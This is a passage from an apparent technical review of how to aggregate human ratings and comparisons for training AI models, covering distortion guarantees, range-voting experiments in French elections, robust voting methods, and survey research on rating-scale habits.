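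| k | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by the full scale | Best possible guarantee (NLHF) | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The worst case for all methods combines a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. Suppose k = 5 and 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every comparison is then split almost exactly 50–50, so if there are many answers, the developer has almost no chance of identifying A, even though its average utility is about 0.025, two and a half times that of any other answer.

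Distortion guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that comparisons reveal nothing about intensity once people always choose what they prefer. This is a problem for pairs that a developer derives from careful ratings, because the conversion discards the intensities and leaves little inconsistency from which to recover them. Suppose random errors typically move each rating by 3 points. A gap of 10 points then keeps its direction about 99% of the time, which corresponds to a k of roughly 47, and no method could guarantee a distortion much below 23.

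Ordinary RLHF can do far worse when it penalizes drifting from the original model. In one example in the paper by Gölz and colleagues, nearly everyone loves C, mildly likes A and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Almost all the comparisons involve C. With k = 10, a minority of 3 in 10,000 is enough for B to beat C more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never produces C and the penalty keeps C rare, training favors B, whose average utility is about 1/300 of A's.

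This requires the developer to sample C about 22,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of C would have the same effect, so near-duplicates can matter here too. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the model that training starts from. NLHF's guarantee holds however the developer samples the pairs.

Losses with real preferences may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results with held-out ratings. NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-off group. A new method that can serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. But the test treats ratings as utilities that can be averaged across people, so it assumes how much a point is worth to each person.

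Gölz and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, so their analysis leaves out the extra weight of participants who rate more answers.

### Why the guarantees need a common scale

None of these bounds would hold if utilities had no upper limit. Someone who preferred a different answer from the one a method chose might care a million times as much as everyone else, and comparisons wouldn't show it. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) reviews why researchers usually assume that each person's utilities are normalized in the same way, for example to add up to 1. One reason is fairness, since this resembles giving each voter one vote. Another is that people can't gain influence by exaggerating all their utilities. A third, which Aziz calls "somewhat 'self-serving'", is that researchers have little hope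 of proving a useful guarantee without normalization.

The size of the loss therefore depends on the scale that researchers assume. With only two answers, for example, min-max rescaling removes intensities, so the majority's choice always has the highest total. On that scale, a developer loses nothing by discarding intensities.

Gölz and colleagues assume less. They limit utilities to between 0 and 1 but don't require everyone to have the same range, so Tom's could run from 0.40 to 0.55 while Ines's run from 0.20 to 0.80. Their shared k still supplies a common unit, as the assumption of equal noise does for Aouad and colleagues.

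Aziz offers a justification that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. Suppose an outcome achieves at least half of the highest possible total of normalized utilities. Then no other outcome can give everyone at least twice as much utility and someone more than twice as much, because its total would exceed the highest possible. Whether a person's utility has doubled doesn't depend on the unit, so this remains true if we multiply anyone's utilities by any positive number.

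This is a weak guarantee when people disagree. In the worked example, Ana's favorite is A, Carl's is D and Ben's is C, and replacing B with any other answer would make someone worse off. All four answers would therefore pass Aziz's test even if it required the full total instead of half. His argument also covers only changes of unit. If we add a constant to someone's utilities, an outcome that doubled their utility before may no longer double it.

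### When ratings beat rankings

Keeping only the order of people's ratings can discard useful information, even if their use of the scale is completely unpredictable. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assuming that each item has one true value and that each reviewer may distort these values in any way that preserves their order. Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items, and a coin toss decides who scores which. Neither reviewer has compared the two items, so a method that uses only rankings will identify the better one only half the time.

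Always choosing the item with the higher score may be no better than guessing. Suppose a harsh reviewer and a lenient reviewer each score one of two items, assigned at random. The harsh reviewer would give the better item 0.3 and the worse one 0.1, while the lenient reviewer would give them 0.9 and 0.8. The lenient reviewer's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. However, the scores differ by 0.8 when the higher-scored item is better (0.9 against 0.1) and by only 0.5 when it is worse (0.8 against 0.3).

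Wang and Shah use this difference. Their method usually chooses the item with the higher score, but sometimes chooses the other one at random, and does so less often when the gap is large. If g is the gap, one version chooses the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + g / (1 + g)) / 2.

In the example, this method is right 52.8% of the time. It beats guessing for every pair of distortions, because a misleading gap is always smaller than the gap the opposite assignment would have produced. No rule without randomness can do this with two reviewers. Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items when each reviewer scores two of them. They show that their method beats every method that uses only the order of the scores, if all true rankings are equally likely beforehand.

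They also doubt simple corrections for each reviewer, which are often based on too few scores. They quote John Langford, who as program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

The theorem counters the claim that ratings with unknown distortions contain no information beyond their order, but it assumes each item has a single true value, so it doesn't show how to combine ratings from people who want different things. To learn how much each person cares, a developer needs other evidence, such as how much participants would pay to get one answer over another, which at least one dataset records. Wang and Shah limit their claims to careful work such as peer review, because people who rate quickly may give scores that don't match how they would rank the items.

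Protecting against arbitrary distortions reduces accuracy when people use the scale properly. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, choosing the higher score is always right, while Wang and Shah's method is wrong about 38% of the time.

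## Range voting: experiments and models of how voters use the scale

A developer who adds up participants' ratings unchanged is holding a range-voting election. Every voter scores every option on the same bounded scale, and the option with the highest total wins. Approval voting, where voters only approve or disapprove of each option, is range voting with the scores 0 and 1. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, point out that schools and sports competitions add up scores the same way, but they knew of no national presidential election that did.

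Range voting differs from raw averaging mainly in how it handles missing ratings. French researchers who tried it with voters counted a blank as a fixed score, usually the lowest, whereas a developer who averages ratings normally leaves blanks out.

Range voting gives the same result as relative utilitarianism if every voter gives their favorite option the top score and their least liked option the bottom score, and scores the rest in proportion. Each ballot then contains the voter's min-max rescaled utilities. In the worked example, the totals would be the min-max totals multiplied by 100, so B would win again.

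The match can fail when the scale is coarse. If all three had to use whole numbers from 0 to 5 and rounded halves up, the totals would be 5, 7, 8 and 8, and B would lose to C and D. Macé's *Voting with evaluations* therefore calls the method "range voting" when voters may give any value between 0 and 1, and "evaluative voting" when they choose from a fixed list of grades.

### The voter's choice or the analyst's

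Under range voting, each voter decides how much of the scale to use. Under min-max rescaling, the analyst decides for everyone.

A voter who scores from 40 to 60 may mean to be moderate. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes two ways to fill in a score ballot sincerely. Some voters compare the candidates with each other, so their favorite gets the top score. Others compare them with an imagined perfect candidate and an imagined hopeless one, so a voter who finds every real candidate mediocre gives nobody the top score. Min-max rescaling turns the second kind of ballot into the first, discarding a judgment the voter may have made on purpose. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for range voting, describes voters who stay away from the ends of the scale as "abstaining just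 a bit".

The argument for rescaling is that spreading ratings more widely gives a voter more influence, and not everyone knows this. Suppose Ben finds out and stretches his ratings to 0, 25, 100 and 50, while Ana and Carl keep theirs the same. The raw totals become 140, 159, 152 and 110, so B wins instead of A, the answer Ben liked least. Measured by the gap between each person's highest and lowest ratings, Carl used to have two and a half times Ben's influence and now has a fifth of it, though neither has changed his mind about the answers. Spinelli concedes that voters may mistake the ballot for a school grading exercise, in which a teacher has no reason to prefer extreme marks. A voter who uses a narrow range because of that mistake loses influence without having chosen to abstain.

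The developer could explain the rule to participants before they start. That would answer the complaint about ignorance, but it would also show people how to exaggerate. In the preprint *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting*, the voting rule itself equalizes the ballots instead, so voters don't need to know about it.

*Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato, 2014) compares range voting with a rule that lets voters write down any number. Under that rule, one voter can outweigh any number of others by writing a large enough figure, which a bounded scale prevents. Pivato characterizes the two rules with axioms that include "maximal expressiveness" and an absence of "minority overrides". *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a page by advocates of the method, explains that one rule is at least as expressive as another if it accepts every ballot the other accepts and gives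 the same results when voters use only those ballots.

By this definition, range voting is more expressive than min-max rescaling, which in effect accepts only ballots that reach both ends of the scale. The extra expressiveness is the option to cast a weaker vote, which people who value expression will want to keep and people who value equal say will want to remove.

### When extreme scores are the best reply

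A voter who cares only about who wins has a reason to go further than Ben did. In a large election, as in the voting-power argument for standardization, a ballot's chance of breaking a near-tie for first place is roughly proportional to the gap between its scores for the two options. The voter's expected gain is therefore roughly proportional to the sum, over all pairs of options X and Y, of

(chance of a near-tie between X and Y) × (score of X − score of Y) × (utility of X − utility of Y).

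The terms that contain an option's score add up to that score multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the score. The voter does best by giving the option the top score if this number is positive and the bottom score if it is negative. A middle score does equally well only if the number is zero.

For example, Ana values B at 15 points less than A, 83 more than C and 85 more than D. If all near-ties are equally likely, the number for B is positive, so she should raise B from 85 to 100. But if a near-tie between A and B is more than 11.2 times as likely as either a near-tie between B and C or one between B and D, she should give B a 0, even though she likes it nearly as much as A, her favorite.

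Nuñez and Laslier (2014) state in *Preference intensity representation* that two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from their size. A ballot is extremal if it doesn't amount to abstaining and is not a mixture of other available ballots. A score of 50 out of 100 is an even mixture of 0 and 100, so the extremal ballots in range voting use only the two ends of the scale, as approval ballots do. If everyone voted strategically in a large election, range voting would therefore become approval voting, and the scores would no longer show how strongly anyone felt.

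The result fails for small electorates, where a voter may be able to guess the totals and give an option just enough points to pass one rival but not another. An earlier working paper, *Overstating*, finds that voters in small electorates need not exaggerate, and that offering them more grades makes little difference to which options can win.

Under min-max rescaling, people gain nothing by stretching their ratings, but they can still gain by changing where an option falls within their range. In the worked example, B beat C under min-max rescaling by 1.55 to 1.52. If Ben lowers his rating of B from 52 to 50, B's total falls to 1.30 and his favorite, C, wins. This two-point change is much harder to notice than a ballot full of 0s and 100s.

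Differences in how people use the scale matter less if they are unrelated to what people want. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) shows that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, simple rules such as approval voting and the Borda count often pick an option that is best or close to best in total utility, even with very noisy information about how people's utilities compare. The danger for a developer is that exaggeration may be related to what people want. If one side of a dispute tells its supporters to use the ends of the scale, a larger sample won't cancel the effect.

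### Score ballots beside real elections

On April 22, 2012, during the first round of the French presidential election, Baujard, Igersheim, Laslier and their colleagues set up extra ballot boxes in five polling stations in Louvigny, Saint-Etienne and Strasbourg. They invited all 4,319 people who voted there to take part, and 2,340 did. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates. Participants could give each candidate 0, 1 or 2 in Saint-Etienne, −1, 0 or 1 in Louvigny, and anything from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The team told them that these ballots would not affect the election.

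The volunteers leaned left. Of those who reported their official vote, 41% had voted for François Hollande, the Socialist who became president, compared with 33% of all voters at these polling stations and 29% nationwide. Baujard and colleagues therefore used only the 1,294 ballots with a usable answer about the official vote, and weighted them to match the national result. In Strasbourg, for example, the ballot of someone who had voted for the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen counted 4.67 times, and the ballot of someone who had voted for the Green candidate Eva Joly counted 0.29 times.

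Six candidates finished as follows after weighting:

| | Official vote | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bayrou | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The winner stayed the same, but candidates whom many people liked moderately, such as the centrist François Bayrou, generally rose. Candidates with devoted supporters and many opponents fell. On every scale, about half of all voters or more gave Le Pen and the outgoing president, Nicolas Sarkozy, a score from the bottom third. An official ballot doesn't record such dislike, because voters can only name one candidate. (Mélenchon and Bayrou were practically tied on the longest scale, and a later analysis of the same data reverses them.)

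The ballots show little sign of strategic voting. Only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the scale, gave the top score to one candidate and the bottom score to all the others. Yet some of the same people did vote strategically in the official election. In Strasbourg, 8.8% voted for a candidate to whom they did not give their highest score.

Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, looked more closely at the 0–20 scale, which French schools also use. About two thirds of all scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. On this scale, 8.9% of participants scored a candidate they disapproved of on their approval ballot above one they approved of, compared with fewer than 4% on the three-grade scales. Only 2.9% of the scores were 20s, an average of 0.29 per ten-candidate ballot, so at least 70% of participants, after weighting, gave no candidate the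 top score.

A second experiment, during the 2017 election, directly measured how many voters used the full scale. Baujard and colleagues recruited more than half of the voters at two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair and two in Strasbourg, and this time assigned the scales at random. In Hérouville, 83.5% of the 350 people with a 0–3 scale used both ends, but only 65.0% of the 311 people with a 0–5 scale did. Almost everyone gave at least one candidate a 0, so those who didn't use both ends were mostly withholding the top score. Few ballots used only the two ends (11.7% with the 0–3 scale and 4.5% with the 0–5 scale).

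The paper concludes that longer scales give otherwise equal voters unequal weight, and calls this regrettable. The shares of voters who miss the top score probably overstate the problem, because a short scale hides small differences by rounding and the shares don't measure how much influence those voters give up. A voter who thinks her favorite deserves 85% of full marks would give 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, or 17 out of 20. She reaches the top only on the shortest scale, but with 17 out of 20 she still has 85% of the influence she could have had on the contest between her favorite and a candidate she scores 0.

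Uneven use of the scale didn't change the winner in Hérouville. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the radical-left candidate, came first on both longer scales and on the approval ballots, where everyone who distinguishes between candidates has the same spread. The longer scales mostly helped little-known candidates. For example, Jean Lassalle's average score rose from 5% of the maximum on the approval ballots to 12% on the 0–5 scale.

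The scale's labels had a larger effect than its length. In Strasbourg in 2017, some voters scored candidates from 0 to 2 and others from −1 to 1. These scales differ only by a constant, yet Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, averaged 0.14 points above the bottom of the first scale and 0.37 above the bottom of the second, apparently because voters didn't want to give a negative score to someone they had nothing against. Le Pen's average above the bottom hardly differed between the scales. Normalization can't correct this, because subtracting a constant from all of a voter's scores doesn't remove a shift that affects only some candidates.

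The volunteers in these experiments had nothing at stake. The results show that many people leave part of a scale unused when they have no reason to use all of it, and the random allocation in 2017 shows that the design of the scale changes the scores they give. The experiments can't show how many people would exaggerate if the scores decided something. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting in a real election, because parties and journalists would explain how to use the ballot. The weighting also corrects only for how people voted, and people willing to fill in an extra ballot may be unusually keen to express themselves in ways it doesn't correct for.

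### Rescaling people against each other

On Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge online videos to improve recommendations, contributors use the rating scale differently, each rates only a tiny share of the videos, and some may be trying to manipulate the results. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed for this situation. The paper focuses on content moderation and recommendation, but developers who let participants rate different chatbot answers face the same difficulty.

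The team proves that reasonable methods that normalize each person's ratings separately can't always recover even unanimous preferences from incomplete ratings. In their example, everyone agrees that four options are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, but half the voters rate only the first three and the other half only the last three. Min-max rescaling turns the first group's ratings into 0, 0.33 and 1, and the second group's into 0, 0.67 and 1. The averages are then 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, so the middle gap looks four times as large as each outer gap when it is really twice as large.

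The team's algorithm, Mehestan, starts with min-max rescaling and then corrects it by comparing voters who have rated the same things:

- For each pair of voters, it looks at pairs of options that both of them scored differently. It divides the second voter's gap by the first voter's, and averages these ratios. The result is a suggestion for how much to stretch the first voter's scores.
- It averages the suggestions from all comparable voters, limiting how far any one of them can move the result.
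- It finds a constant to add to each voter's scores in a similar way.
- It combines the adjusted scores for each option with a modified median.

In the example, both groups have a gap of 0.67 between the two options they share, so no stretching is needed. The constants are −0.17 for the first group and 0.17 for the second. The four options end up at −0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 1.17, with the middle gap twice the size of each outer gap.

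Mehestan also guarantees that removing any one voter changes no option's score by more than a chosen limit, L. Ordinary averages and medians don't guarantee this, because a single malicious voter fully controls the score of an option that nobody else has rated. The modified median pulls scores toward zero unless enough voters support them. Used alone with a limit of 0.1, it turns a single rating of 1 into a score of 0.1, and the score reaches 1 only when ten voters give that rating.

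This caution has a price. The guarantee of recovering unanimous preferences requires the number of voters per option to exceed

(8 / L) × (largest gap between options / smallest gap)².

For the four options above and a limit of 0.1, that is 1,280 voters. Far fewer were enough in the team's simulations, which had 150 voters and 300 options. Mehestan recovered the true scores well when voters rated enough of the options. When ratings were very sparse, it did worse than min-max rescaling followed by a median, because too few voters had rated the same options.

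Both the proof and the simulations assume that honest voters agree and differ only in how they use the scale. Disagreement can distort the ratios between voters' score gaps. After min-max rescaling, Carl's gap between B and C in the worked example is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.75, so matching them on this pair alone would stretch Carl's scores fifteenfold. *Solidago* (2022), which describes Tournesol's scoring pipeline, estimates such ratios with a more robust average to reduce noise. It also uses a set of calibration contributors to establish the common scale, so whoever selects them has some control over everyone else's influence.

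Mehestan, like min-max rescaling, prevents voters from choosing to be moderate. Allouah and colleagues treat two sets of scores as equivalent if they differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, so a voter who scores from 40 to 60 can't show that the narrow range is deliberate. Mehestan also limits each voter's influence. This restricts the damage from lying but doesn't make honesty the best strategy, and the paper leaves that question open. A group can get around the limit by acting together, because ten voters can move a score ten times as far as one.

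### Strategic participants in preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses small examples from two existing methods to show that when developers train a model on several people's preferences, a participant can also gain by misreporting theirs. Pessimistic Social Welfare favors the behavior with the highest total reward across participants, estimated cautiously, while MaxMin-RLHF favors the behavior that is best for the worst-off participant.

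In the example for MaxMin-RLHF, two participants have these rewards for two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First participant | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second participant | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| First participant, after shrinking both rewards by a third | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If both participants report honestly, the lowest reward is 0.50 for A and 0.375 for B, so the method chooses A. The first participant prefers B and can get it by reducing both of their reported rewards by a third. This lowers the minimum for A to 0.33, below the 0.375 for B, so the method chooses B. Under range voting, voters can gain by exaggerating, but here a participant gains by understating, because the method gives the most weight to whoever appears worst off.

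Min-max rescaling would prevent this particular trick, since a participant who shrank all their rewards would have the same rescaled rewards as before. But with only two answers, the method could not choose between them, because each answer would score 0 for one of the participants.

Misreporting is harder in ordinary preference training, where participants usually compare answers instead of supplying rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who wanted to appear to have weaker preferences would sometimes have to choose the answer they like less. The constructed examples prove that a participant who knows the method and the other person's preferences can gain by misreporting, but they don't show that real participants have tried it.

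## Survey and rating studies: does a wide spread show strong opinions or a habit?

The case for normalization as a repair rests on the empirical claim that when people rate the same things with different spreads, they differ mostly in how they use the scale and only a little in how strongly they feel. Survey researchers have studied this for decades, mainly with ratings of happiness and life satisfaction. They call a habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever the question, a response style.

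Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, describe two common response styles. People with an acquiescent style agree with almost anything, and may rate themselves 4 out of 5 for both being outgoing and being shy. People with an extreme style choose more extreme numbers than their views warrant. Acquiescence raises all of a person's ratings, so it doesn't affect how the answers compare when everyone rates the same ones. Extreme responding widens the gaps between a person's ratings, which gives that person more influence when raw ratings are averaged.

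*The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, gives two conditions for taking ratings at face value. Each step on the scale must represent the same change in feeling for any one person, and a given number must mean the same thing to different people. Min-max rescaling and standardization assume that the first condition holds and are meant to correct for failures of the second.

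### Separating habit from feeling

The simplest correction is to standardize each person's answers, as a developer might do with Ines's and Tom's. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, point out that this confuses habits in using the scale with real differences. Someone's ratings may vary widely because some parts of their life are going well and others badly.

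Some researchers measure people's rating habits with unrelated questions, such as items picked at random from various psychological questionnaires. This works only if the habit is all that links those answers to answers on the topic being studied, which is hard to ensure for a topic as broad as life satisfaction. Others use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people or situations. Everyone rates the same description, so differences in the ratings should come from differences in how people use the scale. But the economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that readers may fill in missing details from their own lives or sympathize with the imaginary person to different degrees.

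Benjamin and colleagues used both kinds of question in one survey of US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and analyzed answers from 3,358 people who passed strict quality checks. Each person rated 33 aspects of their own well-being on a slider from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions, which are designed to have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. The other nine were vignettes on topics such as having a good or bad memory.

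People who spread their ratings widely on the calibration questions also tended to do so when rating their own lives. The two spreads correlated at 0.12 for the visual questions and 0.46 for the vignettes. A circle's darkness has nothing to do with how someone's life is going, so even the weaker correlation is good evidence that habit affects the ratings.

The correlations are much weaker evidence that habit explains most of the differences. Squaring them shows that spread on the visual questions accounts for about 1% of the variation in spread on the well-being questions, and spread on the vignettes for about 21%. Both figures probably understate the role of habit, because nine ratings give only a rough estimate of how someone uses a scale. The visual questions would also miss habits that appear only when people rate feelings. But the vignette figure may be too high if people rated the imaginary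 situations partly by their own lives.

### How large the habits are

Benjamin and colleagues found that one person's calibration ratings are close to a straight-line function of another's, apart from random error. They therefore describe each person's scale use with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher:

rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common rating − 60) + error.

The common rating is what people would give on average for the same thing, and 60 is roughly the point around which people's use of the scale differs. The shifter cancels when we compare two ratings by the same person, but the stretcher multiplies the gap between them. Under raw averaging, habit therefore multiplies that person's influence by the stretcher.

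The average stretcher is 1, and the team estimates that 95% of people have one between 0.4 and 1.6. Someone at the top of that range has four times the influence of someone at the bottom, even if they feel the same. Ines's and Tom's spreads also differ by a factor of four, so habit alone could explain the difference, but such a pair would be unusual. If stretchers follow the bell curve that the team fitted, about 2% of random pairs would differ by a factor of four or more, and about one pair in seven by a factor of two or more.

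The habits also last. After 2,472 people answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, the team estimated that 89% of the variation in stretchers was persistent, compared with 55% for shifters. These questions had nothing to do with strong views. Repeating ordinary opinion questions would be less informative, because someone with stable strong views would also give widely spread ratings both times.

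As a check, the team asked people to rate their height on the 0–100 scale and also report it in feet and inches. If the scale ratings were perfect, a one-standard-deviation increase in reported height would go with a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating. The actual increase was 0.49 standard deviations, and adjusting the ratings raised it to 0.85. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The adjustment also removes estimated random error, so habit does not account for all of the gap.

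Random error is the larger problem in these data. For the four main well-being questions, adjustment removed more than half of the variance between people, and about four fifths of that reduction came from random error. Dividing by a participant's spread can't remove random error.

Even with 18 calibration questions, Benjamin and colleagues could not estimate individual stretchers precisely. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.38 across people and an average standard error of 0.27, so about half of their variance was noise. A person whose true stretcher is 0.4 could easily get an estimate of 0.13, and dividing by that would give them about three times the weight they should have. Benjamin and colleagues therefore adjust group figures such as averages instead of dividing by anyone's estimated stretcher.

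Their formula for the error in an average is useful to a developer too. Applied to the gap between two answers, it becomes

average raw gap = average gap on the common scale + covariance between stretchers and gaps.

If people's rating habits are unrelated to which answer they prefer, the covariance is zero, and averaging a large group's raw ratings gives the same result as correcting everyone's habits perfectly. If people who habitually spread their ratings widely instead lean slightly toward answer A, with a correlation of 0.1, the raw average will be off. When the factor by which people stretch their ratings has a standard deviation of 0.3 and individual gaps between A and B have a standard deviation of 30 points, the error is 0.1 × 0.3 × 30, or 0.9 points in A's favor, which would matter only if A and B were nearly tied.

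In the survey, people who stretched the scale more tended to have lower well-being, so the raw average was almost always lower than the adjusted one. A developer therefore can't assume that rating habits will cancel out, but they matter mainly when they are correlated with what people want.

### Do people act on their ratings?

Calibration questions measure habits, but researchers can also look for evidence of feeling by checking whether people's ratings predict what they would do if they meant them. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over 20 to 35 years, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, and Kaiser and Oswald checked whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went into the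 hospital in the following year.

In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education, employment and marital status. For British job changes, for example, the rating model explained 4.4% of the variation, and the economic and social model explained 2.0%. In Australia, though, the economic and social facts predicted moves better.

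Low ratings might predict exits only because some people both complain more and move more, so Kaiser and Oswald also compared people with themselves over time, adjusting for changes in income and family circumstances. When someone's satisfaction fell below its usual level, their chance of leaving still rose, in most cases by roughly the same amount for each point lost.

This is good evidence that the distances between a person's ratings mean something, so it counts against the rank transform, which discards them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) likewise found only mild departures from equal steps in an experiment. Applying such departures to more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers rarely changed the direction of the effects, but it made their relative sizes unreliable. Pooling depends on relative sizes, and under min-max rescaling a five-point change in one of Ana's ratings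 changed the winner.

Kaiser and Oswald's results don't show that a point on the scale means the same to different people. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in their average ratings, but the analysis still fits one relationship between ratings and actions for everyone. One could test whether spread is a habit by estimating the relationship separately for wide and narrow raters. Suppose each point of lost job satisfaction raises a wide rater's chance of quitting by one percentage point and a narrow rater's by four. This would suggest that the narrow rater compresses the scale. According to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser thought comparing population groups, such as men and women, would be an interesting next step.

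Even that test's result could have another explanation. The narrow rater might find it easier to get another job and so leave over a smaller disappointment. To attribute the difference to scale use, a researcher would have to assume that equal feelings make different people equally likely to act.

### Who gains when everyone gets the same spread

Benjamin and colleagues also compared stretchers across groups. Because the calibration questions have the same true answer for everyone, these differences are a better measure of habit than differences in opinion ratings would be. The table below uses their estimates to show how much extra influence some groups would have under raw averaging if all groups felt equally strongly. It assumes that the two groups in each comparison lie equally far above and below the average stretcher of 1, and that their other measured traits are the same.

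| Group with the wider habit | Group with the narrower habit | Difference in stretcher | Ratio of influence before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | Employed full-time | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Never attends religious services | Attends more than once a week | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Not married | Married | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| All three traits together | All three traits together | 0.39 | 1.48 |

Correcting for these habits would bring each ratio down to 1. Influence would shift from single, unemployed and secular people to married, employed and religious people. People with higher incomes would also lose a little influence, because they too spread their ratings more widely.

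But standardizing opinion ratings would remove real differences in feeling along with the habit. Suppose participants are rating answers about unemployment benefits, and unemployed people care about them twice as much as people with full-time jobs. If influence should match strength of feeling, each unemployed participant should have twice the influence of an employed one. Raw averaging would give them about 2.3 times the influence, which is 14% too much, while standardizing would give them equal influence, which is half what they should have. With group habits as small as these, a moderate difference in feeling is enough to make standardizing less accurate than raw averaging.

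The results for college graduates point to a possible advantage of standardization. The spread of their calibration ratings was 0.9 points narrower than other people's, but their stretchers were not reliably different. Random error widens a person's spread without stretching the scale, so graduates may have made fewer errors. Standardization would reasonably give less weight to people whose carelessness widened their spread, but it would also give less weight to people whose spread was wide because they held strong opinions.

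The demographic traits together explained only 14% of the variance in stretchers, so most differences in habit lie within groups, and correcting a whole group by one factor would not remove them. The sizes of the group differences are provisional, because the study is a working paper and its sample was younger and better educated than the US population.

Multiplying a person's ratings by a constant can't correct every habit. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who answer well-being questions using only a few prominent numbers on the scale. Education predicts who does this, and income predicts it less strongly. He finds that ignoring the habit leads researchers to underestimate how much education and income contribute to life satisfaction. If a participant uses only 0, 50 and 100, dividing by the standard deviation moves these three numbers closer together but doesn't recover the gradations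 the participant left out.

### Adjusting a person or adjusting a group

Fischer and Milfont classify corrections for response style according to whose ratings are used to compute the average and standard deviation. That choice determines which differences the correction removes.

A within-person adjustment, such as standardization, uses one person's answers to all the questions. Fischer and Milfont explain that it treats everyone as having the same fixed total to divide. If a researcher adjusts people's reports of how often they laugh and cry this way, the results show only how much each person laughs compared with how much they cry, and no longer show that one person does far more of both. Similarly, adjusting the body measurements of a mouse and an elephant could lead someone to conclude that the mouse has the longer tail.

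The psychologist Lou Hicks warned in 1970, in a passage Fischer and Milfont quote, that a person's adjusted score is "not comparable with" other people's scores. A developer who standardizes ratings and then adds them up treats them as comparable, so she needs another reason to add them, such as giving each rater an equal say.

The usual within-group adjustment takes each question separately, subtracts the group's average answer, and divides by the standard deviation across the group's members. It shows whether someone laughs a lot compared with their group, but erases the differences between groups. It would be useless for pooling ratings of AI answers. In the worked example, Ana, Carl and Ben gave answer A an average of 63.3, so their ratings would become 36.7, −23.3 and −13.3 before the division. These add up to zero. The same would happen for every other answer, so all four would tie.

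Fischer and Milfont describe another version that a developer could use, which takes the average and standard deviation over all the questions and all the members of a group, such as a country. Every member's ratings are then divided by the same number, so if Ines and Tom belonged to the same country, she would keep four times his influence. This version removes a country's shared habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, but it also removes any real tendency of people there to care more or less about the questions.

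Group habits in using rating scales could matter more in an international project than in Benjamin and colleagues' US survey. Fischer and Milfont report that Japanese participants typically choose the middle of a scale whatever the question. Surveys may therefore show no difference in commitment between Japanese and American workers, even though behavior suggests the Japanese are much more committed.

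Fischer and Milfont recommend estimating response styles directly instead of adjusting for them without knowing how large they are. In one example, they adjusted 150 students' answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire within each person. Only two of the five personality traits the questionnaire measures still emerged from the data to the usual standard. The example shows that the adjustment can remove more than habit, though it concerns patterns across many questions and so doesn't show that totals of standardized ratings pick the wrong answer.

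### One scale for everyone, or one for each

Raj applied the same idea of a shift and a stretch to ratings of chatbot answers by fitting offsets and slopes for PRISM participants. His 2026 workshop paper compares three ways of predicting ratings that were left out of the fit.

| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate offset and slope for each participant | 23.73 |
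| Separate values, pulled toward the average | 23.33 |

One scale for everyone ignores real differences between participants. A separate scale for each takes account of them, but someone who has rated only a few answers may look generous or harsh by chance. The third method, called shrinkage, is a compromise. It sets each participant's value to

w × (the participant's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average over participants),

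where w = (variance between participants) / (variance between participants + error variance of the participant's estimate).

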